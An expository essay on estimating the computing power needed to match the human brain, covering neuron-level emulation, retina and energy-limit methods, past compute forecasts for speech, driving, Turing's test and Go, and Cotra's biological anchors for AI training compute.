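There is already plenty of compute to emulate the brains of small animals. A fruit fly has about 135,000 neurons, according to *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018). Simulating them all with Hodgkin-Huxley models, at 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, would take 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what one AI chip can do. Collins thinks a good emulation would also have to model each neuron's branches, but a current chip could do even a thousand times as much arithmetic.

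Simulating the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* would take about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which any laptop can manage. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith was writing in 2020, a researcher trying to simulate the worm said that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. Zanichelli and colleagues found that models have since reproduced specific behaviors. Researchers mainly lack data. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, and researchers have rarely recorded an animal's neural activity and then mapped the same animal's wiring.

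Research teams have used large GPU clusters to run simulations that approach the size of a human brain, with simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations of mammal-sized brains are now memory and the connections between chips, rather than processing power.

By a rough calculation, simulating a brain takes far more chips for memory bandwidth than for arithmetic. Nvidia's Rubin chip, which entered volume production in 2026, peaks at about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and reads its memory at about 22 terabytes a second, by Sharma's figures. Updating 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond at one FLOP each takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 20 chips. If each synapse takes up one byte, the machine also has to read 10¹⁵ bytes a thousand times a second, which takes the memory bandwidth of about 45,000 chips.

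Updating only the synapses that receive a spike would cut the amount of data read by a factor of 1,000 or more. But all the synapses still have to be in memory, which takes more than 3,000 chips at 300 gigabytes each. One byte per synapse is also too low, because the machine has to store which neurons each synapse connects, and identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes 37 bits. Each spike then has to reach thousands of other neurons, many of them stored on other chips. The estimate for the same simulation is therefore 20 chips or tens of thousands, depending on which resource you count.

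### Imitating one neuron

The best evidence that Carlsmith's range might be much too low comes from an attempt to imitate a single neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex, then trained an artificial neural network to predict the model's output to the millisecond. They needed a surprisingly big network, with seven layers of 128 channels each.

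Carlsmith calculated the compute needed to run this network. The first layer takes input from 1,278 synapses over 35 time steps and feeds 128 channels, which requires 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiply-and-add operations. The other six layers require 3.4 million, bringing the total to roughly 10 million per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, counting each operation as two FLOPs. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range.

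Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed the receptors' effects from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. They said that their network was only an upper bound on the size needed and that a much smaller one might exist.

In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues introduced the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, which has internal memories that fade at different speeds, as processes in a real neuron do. It matched the same detailed model with fewer than ten thousand trainable parameters, where the earlier network had needed millions. If each parameter is used in one multiply-and-add per millisecond, a neuron would need about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, and a brain of 10¹¹ neurons would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

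The estimate fell about a thousandfold even though the neuron being imitated was the same, so most of the original 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s came from using an unsuitable architecture. But the new figure is still 20 times the top of Carlsmith's range, which is some reason to think that neurons do more computation than estimates based on synapse counts allow for.

How much more depends on whether the brain needs this kind of accuracy. Both networks had to predict a neuron's output in fine detail, and much of that detail may not matter for what the brain does. Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a neuron can do whatever the network that predicts it can do. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can perform the supercomputer's other tasks. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this directly by teaching a real neuron to do something that normally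 takes a large network, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures, but Paul Christiano was very skeptical that the test would succeed.

### The case for higher figures

The philosopher Paul Thagard arrived at 10²¹ calculations per second by treating the brain's proteins, rather than its neurons, as processors. Proteins carry out complex chemistry inside cells, and some of it is involved in learning.

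Carlsmith replies that what happens inside a neuron can affect the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest. Much of the chemistry is also slow. Some reactions take seconds and switching on a gene takes minutes, while spikes arrive at the brain's synapses at least 10¹³ times a second. But enough slow processes can still take a lot of compute to model, and the neuroscientist Eve Marder points out that slow and fast processes constantly interact in a real nervous system.

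Sandberg has a different objection. GPUs could already transcribe speech fairly well in 2015. If a brain did 10²² FLOP/s, a GPU running at 10¹¹ FLOP/s would have a hundred-billionth of its capacity. Understanding speech may take up only a small part of the brain, but surely more than a hundred-billionth of it.

Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, are a more serious worry. They can produce spikes of their own as well as pass signals along. In one set of measurements in living animals, the dendrites had five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body.

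Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of the dendrites limits the extra compute. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a 10-FLOP formula to decide whether to fire uses 1,010 FLOP in total. If it instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own formula before passing on the result, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendritic tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so even in the extreme case the total goes up by a factor of about 11.

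This argument works well if we count computation for every input at every time step, but much less well for the synapse count, which includes computation only when a spike arrives. If a neuron has 1,000 synapses and each receives an average of one spike per second, one spike arrives per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If the neuron has 100 branches that we must recalculate every millisecond, we need about 1,100 FLOP instead. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem and considers dendrites the largest uncertainty about what determines when a neuron fires.

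Some of the brain's other cells, the glia, clearly do more than support the neurons, which biologists long believed was their only role. In zebrafish, glial cells seem to track whether the animal's efforts are succeeding, and make it change its behavior when they aren't. There are about as many glia as neurons, so if each takes as much compute to model as a neuron, including them would only double the estimate. Glia also use little energy, about 3% as much per cell as neurons by one estimate, which suggests they don't do most of the computing. But a single glial cell may be in contact with two million synapses, so it might take more compute to model than a neuron.

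It is hard to know how much to trust any of these replies, because even basic claims in this field have turned out to be wrong. Textbooks used to say the brain had ten glial cells for every neuron, until better counting methods showed a ratio of about one to one.

Much of the disagreement comes from experts' different starting assumptions. Carlsmith found that some start with a simple model that has worked in a few places and want evidence before adding to it, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. Such evidence is lacking for most of the brain, so both groups tend to keep their initial assumptions. Carlsmith leans toward the simple models and gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

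### Scaling up from a known part

The functional method avoids these arguments by ignoring how neurons work. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibers. Moravec assumed that each fiber reports on edges and movement in one small patch of the image, and he knew from his work on robot vision that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations. People stop seeing separate images at around ten frames per second, so he allowed ten detections per second for each fiber:

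10⁶ fibers × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. Moravec rounded this ratio up to 100,000, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

Both steps are open to question. Scaling up by the number of neurons instead of by weight gives 10¹² to 10¹³, and scaling by synapses gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The retina also does more than detect edges and movement, such as anticipating where a moving object is going and signaling when a flash is missing from a regular series. And it probably learns much less than the rest of the brain, so it may be a poor sample.

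Newer models of the retina give much higher figures. Carlsmith estimated that modeling a whole human retina would take 10¹³ FLOP/s with one neural network that predicts the spikes of individual retinal cells, and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with another. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

These networks, though, are meant to reproduce exactly what the cells do, while Moravec's programs only had to find edges. One such network would use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the responses of 2,500 cells to a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, can process ten color images of 224 by 224 pixels every second with half as much compute, and it also recognizes the objects in them. Doing the cells' job and more can therefore take less compute than imitating the cells.

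Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes about future technologies, made similar comparisons in 2019 using deep learning systems. A speech recognizer about as accurate as a human ran on 10⁹ FLOP/s. If recognizing speech uses at least 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain is equivalent to no more than 10¹² FLOP/s. A translation system used 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. If equivalent work uses 1% of the brain, the total is 10¹³ FLOP/s. Drexler concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain.

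The weak point is the percentage. Carlsmith applied the same method to EfficientNet-B2 and got estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, depending on how much of the visual cortex he assumed it replaces and how much bigger he assumed it would have to be to see as well as a person. He calls these numbers "very made-up". A more basic problem is that there may be no right percentage. He compares the question to asking, "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" Similarly, the 100-billion-parameter language model discussed earlier uses about 10¹³ FLOP/s when it writes 50 tokens a second, but nobody can say what share of a brain it replaces.

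### The energy ceiling

The limit method puts a number on the minimum energy for erasing a bit. By Landauer's principle it is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvins, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain's 20 watts therefore allow it to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

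Sandberg published a higher limit, 1.6 × 10²², because he used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. That figure looks like a slip, since it is what you get by using the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm. The error is small by the standards of this field, but it affects one of his conclusions. He calculated that if every synapse were as complicated as a Hodgkin-Huxley model, the brain would be working within a factor of 17 of the physical limit, but the corrected factor is 7.

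A limit on how many bits the brain can erase per second gives a ceiling on FLOP/s only if we know something about how the brain computes. If it worked like a digital chip, each 8-bit operation would erase at least 8 bits, and the ceiling would be about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplier circuits in real chips erase around 500 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the ceiling to about 10¹⁹. But the brain isn't a digital chip, and in principle a machine can compute without erasing anything, as long as every step can be run backwards.

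The experts Carlsmith consulted mostly doubted that the brain operates near the Landauer limit, because its machinery seems wasteful. A single spike uses at least ten billion times kT and may carry about one bit to the next neuron. By contrast, the machinery that builds proteins in our cells comes within about a factor of ten of the limit.

The brain may well erase far fewer bits than its energy supply allows. Sandberg cites a study in which simple model neurons lose about one bit of information per spike. If each neuron spiked once per second, a whole brain of them would lose 10¹¹ bits per second, more than ten orders of magnitude below the energy limit.

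The ceiling still helps interpret the 2008 table. An emulation that tracks the metabolome would take 10²⁵ FLOP/s, over a thousand times the number of bits the brain can erase in a second. Both figures can be right, because calculating what every molecule does can take far more work than whatever computing the molecules do for the brain. The gap does suggest that a brain emulation needing 10²⁵ FLOP/s would use most of that compute to simulate chemistry.

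People have also argued in the other direction, that computers use too much energy for a thinking machine to be possible. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the capabilities of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of the power used by all of humanity. Sandberg couldn't tell what brain model Krauss had used, but calculated that the figure implied about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second on the computers of the time. He observed that you can get any energy figure you like by choosing the number of operations first. At the 10¹² FLOP per joule that Sharma assumes for AI hardware in 2026, 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take 400 megawatts, while 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take one kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater.

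Sandberg's main objection was that a machine doesn't have to think the way we do. Adding a thousand numbers might take a person an hour and would use billions of neurons the whole time, while a computer does it in microseconds.

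## Past estimates for systems that were later built another way

The best test of an estimate for an unbuilt system is to build the system and measure how much compute it uses. Several old estimates have now been tested this way, and the builders usually chose a different design from the one the estimator had in mind.

An estimate gives the amount of compute, X, that a system with design D would need to do task T. If X is wrong for D because the estimator miscalculated or started from a wrong number, the mistake is an *arithmetic error*. Sandberg made one when he used the wrong logarithm, which changed his result by a factor of about two. If X is about right for D but engineers build a different design, the mistake is a *design error*, which can be far larger. Design errors also hide arithmetic errors, because nobody measures how much compute D needs if nobody builds it. Sometimes the system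 that engineers build does an easier or harder task than T, so the compute it uses is weak evidence about X.

### Turing's billion bits

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the 70% figure was a forecast, not the pass mark. Turing's criterion was whether interrogators are wrong as often as they are when a man pretends to be a woman.

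Turing based his storage figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favored the low end and thought that only a small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking. He then calculated how long it would take to write a program of the size he had estimated. At his own rate of about 1,000 digits a day, sixty people working every day for fifty years could write 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, if they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

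Turing was right about storage. The Manchester computer he used held about 165,000 bits, and by 2000 an ordinary home computer with 128 megabytes of memory held about 10⁹ bits. But nobody yet had a program that could play the imitation game well. Language models eventually played it well, and they are much closer to Turing's taught child than to the work of his sixty programmers. *Who are you?* describes experiments in which interrogators took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, and GPT-4.5 in 73% when its instructions gave it a character to play, both above the 30% that Turing's forecast required.

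OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, but the 100-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier would fill 1.6 × 10¹² bits, 1,600 times Turing's figure. Turing's estimate of speed was further off. He thought computers probably didn't need to get any faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That might be true for a program that looks up a few written rules at each step, but the example model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At a million operations per second, far faster than any computer of 1950, each token would take more than two days. Turing also guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child, and GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

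Turing's arithmetic was correct, so his error about speed came from the design he assumed. His storage figure might be right, because a large model passing his test doesn't prove that a small one couldn't.

The answer also depends on what counts as passing. In the experiment with GPT-4.5, interrogators took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time. That is only seven percentage points below the 30% Turing forecast, and ELIZA needs far less storage than his 10⁹ bits. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model, a version of GPT-4, for a person. Participants took more than five minutes to decide, so Turing's five-minute limit may make the game much easier for a machine. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges played 36 games in Finnish and were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided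 in 3, which is about what they would have got by guessing.

### A speech budget that held up

In 1971 a group of scientists proposed a five-year program to build a computer that could understand speech, and the US defense research agency ARPA (later DARPA) funded it. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives their targets. The system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, using a 1,000-word vocabulary within one restricted subject, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Processing could take a few times as long as the speech on a machine that did 100 million instructions per second. Reddy converts this to about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

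The targets left the design open, and there was plenty of choice. Reddy counts 10 to 15 decisions that a designer had to make, each with several workable options. His laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University tried several combinations:

- Hearsay-I had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which shared their guesses through a common database. It used 3 to 15 million instructions per second of speech and got 69% of sentences wrong over a wide range of tasks.
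- Dragon combined everything into one network, in which each path was a way of pronouncing an allowed sentence, and searched all the paths. It used 14 to 50 million instructions and got 51% wrong.
- Harpy used a similar network but followed only the best path so far and its close competitors.

In September 1976 Harpy met the targets. It handled a 1,011-word vocabulary, got the meaning wrong 5% of the time, and ran about ten times faster than required, using roughly 30 million instructions per second of speech. Hearsay-II, the laboratory's other main system that year, was 2 to 20 times slower, so it needed roughly 60 to 600 million, and it got the meaning wrong 16% of the time. The budget was therefore about right for Hearsay-II but ten times too high for Harpy.

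Reddy calls this one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget. It helped that the group had set a maximum, so a design that needed less compute couldn't prove them wrong, and had defined the task precisely enough for anyone to check. But their figure left out preparation. Harpy was fast partly because its makers compiled the grammar and pronunciations into the network beforehand, and it used templates fitted to each speaker's voice. In a test with spoken digits, replacing these with general templates raised the error rate from 2% to 7%.

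In another 1983 estimate, DARPA put the compute needed for a harder system, which would understand 10,000 words in natural sentences from any speaker, at 20 billion instructions per second. The human-level speech recognizer in Drexler's 2019 comparison ran on 10⁹ FLOP/s, using a design that DARPA's planners can't have had in mind. DARPA's figure again looks like enough, perhaps by a factor of 20, although an instruction isn't exactly a FLOP and training the recognizer took extra compute.

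### A vehicle that only had to follow the road

That 1983 estimate was part of Strategic Computing, a DARPA program to develop intelligent machines for the military. One was a reconnaissance vehicle that would drive itself up to 50 km across country, at speeds up to 60 km/h. A vision system would turn camera images into a description of roads, obstacles and landmarks. A second system, with about 6,500 written rules, would use that description to plan the route and steer.

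The planners scaled up from laboratory experiments and estimated that the vehicle's vision would take 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. They described a university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved down a corridor. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers a meter in 0.06 seconds, so it would have to compute 15,000 times faster. If the robot's computer ran a million instructions per second, as was typical of laboratory machines at the time, the vehicle would need 15 billion. Time's *Over Hill, over Dale* later reported a requirement of nearly 10 billion, about ten times the speed of the supercomputers of the day.

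Elsewhere the planners estimated that their long-range goals would need a trillion operations per second, which they said called for a millionfold improvement. But they put the speed of affordable machines at just under 100 million operations per second, so the improvement needed was only about ten thousandfold. Unless they had much slower machines in mind, they made an arithmetic error of a factor of 100.

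A few years later, Carnegie Mellon had a van that could follow a road with much less computing. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes the driver, a small neural network that takes in a coarse picture of the road and puts out a steering direction, with no description of the scene in between. The program that produced the trillion-operation estimate also helped pay for the research. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes an even smaller network, with 960 inputs, 5 units in the middle and 30 outputs, or 960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 connections. At 2 FLOP per connection and 25 images per second, it needed about 250,000 FLOP/s, at least 40,000 times less than the planners' estimate.

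This leaves out the work of shrinking the camera picture to 30 by 32 points. If the computer averaged every pixel of a 512-by-480 picture, it would need another 6 million operations per second, 25 times as many as the network uses. The gap would still be more than a thousandfold.

Training added very little compute. While a person drove the van for about five minutes, the computer made roughly 50 passes through a set of 200 images. At 6 FLOP per connection for each image, training took 3 × 10⁸ FLOP, as much as the network used in 20 minutes of driving. An earlier version trained for half an hour on artificial pictures of roads, and Pomerleau notes that colleagues had spent many months programming and adjusting conventional methods to get similar performance.

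The task had changed as well as the design, so design alone may not explain the error of four or five orders of magnitude. ALVINN followed roads at up to 20 miles (32 km) an hour, the van's top speed. Its early version swerved between the two directions at forks, and the later one drove for up to half a mile before reaching the end of the road or a difficult intersection. It didn't plan routes, recognize landmarks or look for enemy vehicles. VisionBib's *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC* records later runs at 55 miles an hour, but on highways with light traffic.

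A rival system suggests that much of the reduction in compute came from the easier task. Ernst Dickmanns's vehicle drove at up to 60 miles an hour on German motorways without any learning, because programmers had told it which features to track, such as the painted lines. Dickmanns said that driving only on highways required relatively little image processing. Nobody built the cross-country scout in the form the planners described, so ALVINN doesn't show whether a trillion operations per second was too many or too few for the scout.

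### Go by search

Go is a better test, because the task stayed the same. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed the chips for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, argued in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that the method that had worked in chess could bring a machine to world-champion level in Go within ten years. At the time, the best Go programs couldn't beat good human players.

In that method, the program looks ahead by listing its legal moves, then the possible replies, and so on, which produces a branching tree of positions. Each level of the tree is a *ply*, a single move by one player. When the program has gone deep enough, it scores the final positions with a formula and works backwards to find the best move. Deep Blue searched 12 plies ahead and examined about 200 million positions per second. Its formula was no better than an average amateur at evaluating a single position, but because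 it examined so many, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Hsu had extrapolated from speed before. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), he recalls wanting to see what would happen if a chess machine like Belle, one of the leading machines of the early 1980s, ran a thousand times faster. Each extra ply of search multiplied the work by about six and raised a program's rating by 200 to 300 points, so a thousandfold speedup would add nearly four plies, or 750 to 1,150 points. He later judged the extrapolation "partly true", since deeper search kept helping, but so did improvements to the scoring formula and to the choice of moves.

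In Go, a player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with about 38 in chess. Looking 12 plies ahead without any shortcuts would mean examining 200¹² ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ positions. Hsu cut this down in two steps:

- In alpha-beta pruning, the program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already considered. This reduces the effective number of choices to about the square root of 200, and the total to 200⁶ ≈ 6 × 10¹³.
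- In null-move pruning, the program asks whether a player would still be doing well after giving up a turn, and stops searching there if the answer is yes. Used repeatedly, this takes the square root again, which leaves 200³ = 8 million positions.

Deep Blue could have searched 8 million positions in a twentieth of a second, so the size of the search tree, which most people saw as the obstacle, wasn't a problem for Hsu.

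Scoring the final positions takes far more computation in Go than in chess. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a rough score. In Go, stones count only if the opponent can't capture them, and checking this for one group of stones may require searching 1,000 to 1,000,000 further positions. There are often more than ten such groups, and they affect each other, so in the worst case the numbers of positions for each group multiply. Hsu hoped that the program could store and reuse the result of each local fight, which might limit the search to a million positions or fewer for each position it scored.

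That meant searching about a million times faster than Deep Blue, or more than 10¹⁴ positions per second. Hsu expected to gain a factor of 100 by putting a better Deep Blue on one modern chip, another 100 by using 480 such chips, and another 100 from ten years of progress in chip manufacturing. His "gut feeling" was that 10¹² positions per second would be enough.

### Go by learning

Other programmers were already avoiding the scoring problem. IEEE Spectrum (2014) describes Fuego, a program with almost no knowledge of Go that chose its moves by random trials and statistics. From a given position, such a program plays many games to the end with random moves and counts its wins. The winner is easy to determine at the end of a game, so the program never has to work out which stones are safe.

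In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. This was within the ten years Hsu had predicted, but AlphaGo used a different method. One neural network suggested promising moves and another estimated the chance of winning from a position. Both had learned from large numbers of games. AlphaGo still looked ahead, but DeepMind reported that in an earlier match the program had examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

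The arithmetic is easiest to follow for AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned only by playing itself. DeepMind's description of it includes a search of 1,600 positions in about 0.4 seconds, or 4,000 per second. That is 25 billion times fewer than Hsu planned. But each position cost far more. The network had 39 main layers, and at each of the board's 361 points a layer combined 256 numbers from each of 9 neighboring points into 256 new ones:

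39 × 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 × 2 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per position

AlphaGo Zero used about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s when it played. To compare this with Hsu's machine, we need the number of operations per position in a brute-force search, which Hsu doesn't give. We assume it was 100, which is only a guess.

| | Hsu's planned machine | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Positions searched per second | 10¹⁴ | 4,000 |
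| Positions scored per second | 10⁸ | 4,000 |
| Operations per scored position | 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Operations per second | 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10¹³ |
| Training compute | none | about 3 × 10²² |

The gap is a factor of 25 billion when measured in positions, but only about 150 when measured in operations. If Hsu's machine had searched 10¹² positions per second, which was his gut feeling, it would have used 10¹⁴ operations per second, about the same as AlphaGo Zero.

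The table also shows that the learned design saved work by scoring about 25,000 times fewer positions, even though evaluating each one with the network took more than a hundred times as many operations as Hsu's million-position check. The program could score fewer positions because the network evaluated them much better and its suggestions left few moves worth examining. Hsu used search instead because nobody had managed to write a formula for evaluating Go positions that was both fast and good. Training produced a way to evaluate positions that people had been unable to write down.

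Nearly all the training compute went into playing the 4.9 million self-play games. At about 200 moves per game and 1,600 positions per move, the program evaluated 1.6 × 10¹² positions, which took 3 × 10²² FLOP. Learning from the games added little, since they contained only about a billion moves. The finished program would have to play continuously for twelve years to use as much compute as its training.

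At 10¹⁶ operations per second, the search machine could play continuously for about a month before it had used as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's training. Brute force would therefore have taken fewer operations to win a single match if we count training, assuming it worked.

Hsu's proposed Go machine may not have worked. His multiplication is correct, but his figure for scoring a position relied on an untested hope that local results could be reused, and nobody built the machine. He was wrong about which design would win. He may also have been wrong about how much compute his own design needed, but we can't determine that from AlphaGo's success because AlphaGo used a different design.

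### What four cases can't show

These cases aren't a random sample, because people remember failed predictions, especially confident ones. In a famous example that Hsu opens with, Herbert Simon claimed in 1957 that a computer would beat the best chess players within ten years, but it took forty. An estimate that proves about right soon becomes an ordinary budget entry, and few people write about it afterwards. The speech program of 1971 is much less well known than Turing's prediction, though it is the better-documented success.

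Looking only at finished systems also creates a bias in the other direction, toward tasks that turned out to be feasible with the compute available. An old estimate can be checked only if somebody has built a system that does the task. If a task needs vastly more compute than anyone guessed, the system may still not exist, and the estimate won't appear on a list like this one.

Of the four estimates, only the 1971 speech budget was clearly right for the task it described. Even if the four had been a random sample, one success would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 80%.

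## Training cost inferred from biology

The figures for the brain's FLOP/s leave out the compute needed to find the right software, which early forecasters mostly ignored. Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the brain's speed, worked out when a computer that fast would be cheap, and expected human-level AI at about that time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, said in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan 2021) that these forecasts predicted human-level AI too early because they underestimated how hard it is to find the right software.

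In the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra tried to add the missing estimate of training compute. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. More precisely, Cotra requires that it make the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

She estimates the compute needed to train one model that would have this effect if many copies of it went to work. She pictures something like a remote worker who can do most jobs about as well and as cheaply as a person. She assumes that developers use the architectures and algorithms of 2020 and have two to five years to work out a design. She later combined the estimate with forecasts of prices, spending and better algorithms to get a date in the early 2050s.

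A *biological anchor* is a quantity from biology that serves as a starting point for guessing how much training compute a machine needs. Cotra used six and gave each a weight, which is her probability that the anchor is about right:

| Anchor | How the figure is calculated | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's FLOP/s × 32 years, then adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Running compute × seconds or minutes per example × number of examples | 10³¹ | 20% |
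| Genome | The same formula, with a parameter for each byte of the genome and years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same formula, with minutes to days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same formula, with weeks to decades per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | FLOP/s of all nervous systems × time since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

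The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and because each anchor has a wide range, the whole estimate spans about 22. Cotra warned in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were "very much in flux".

### One lifetime of learning

Turing guessed that teaching his machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. The lifetime anchor is a version of that idea, with the work measured in FLOP. Cotra takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and allows a billion seconds, about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

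10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate is only about ten times the compute DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra multiplies the estimate by 1,000, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary. One reason is that machines learn much more slowly than people. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Another reason is that the things people make typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts.

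This gives 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra then argues that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, because the profits would be enormous. So she rules out everything below 10²³ and reduces the probability of amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷. These changes remove about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raise its median tenfold to 10²⁸, which is 10,000 times the biological figure.

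The comparison with a child may be unfair because evolution had already shaped the child's brain. Babies may be born with a rough grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language. If so, the compute used in a lifetime covers only the last stage of a much longer process. Cotra gives this as another reason for the factor of 1,000. Developers might have to build in the same knowledge by trial and error, or the model might need extra training to learn it.

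The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so evolution can't have given us detailed, encyclopedic knowledge of the world. But finding a short genome can still take an enormous search, as with the one-megabyte program discussed earlier.

### A network the size of a brain

The three neural network anchors together have 65% of the weight. They start from the brain's running compute and estimate how much compute it would take to train an artificial network of about that size.

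Cotra first sets the compute needed to run the network at 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*, ten times her figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI gives the example of a language model, which processes three or four words in a subjective second, however fast the computer runs.

The factor of ten combines two guesses. Cotra thinks our networks are about a hundred times less efficient than brains, because human designs tend to be worse than nature's. Her example in the interview with Filan is that eyes are smaller and more detailed than cameras and take fewer resources to make. But the model could be somewhat less capable than a person and still transform the economy, which lowers the estimate by a factor of ten.

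Cotra next estimates the number of parameters. Most neural networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per input, and a model working at human speed might process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. From these ranges, she assumes about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Dividing 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second by 30 gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain.

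Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra estimates the number as 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters that is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or two per parameter. The last input is the horizon length, the amount of experience in one example. The full formula is:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of examples

With a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of the short range, this gives:

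10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP

Cotra's stated median is 10³¹, a twentieth of this figure. She combined probability distributions instead of central values, which may explain part of the difference. Her three medians are also slightly inconsistent with each other. Each neural network anchor has a horizon 1,000 times longer than the one before, with everything else the same, so each median should be 1,000 times larger, but it is about 3,000 times larger. The medians are probably accurate to within about an order of magnitude.

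### Would a network that size be able to think?

Even if the brain's running compute is enough for some possible system, it might not be enough for a 2020 neural network. Training improves a network in small steps, so it might also get stuck at a mediocre design that no small step can improve.

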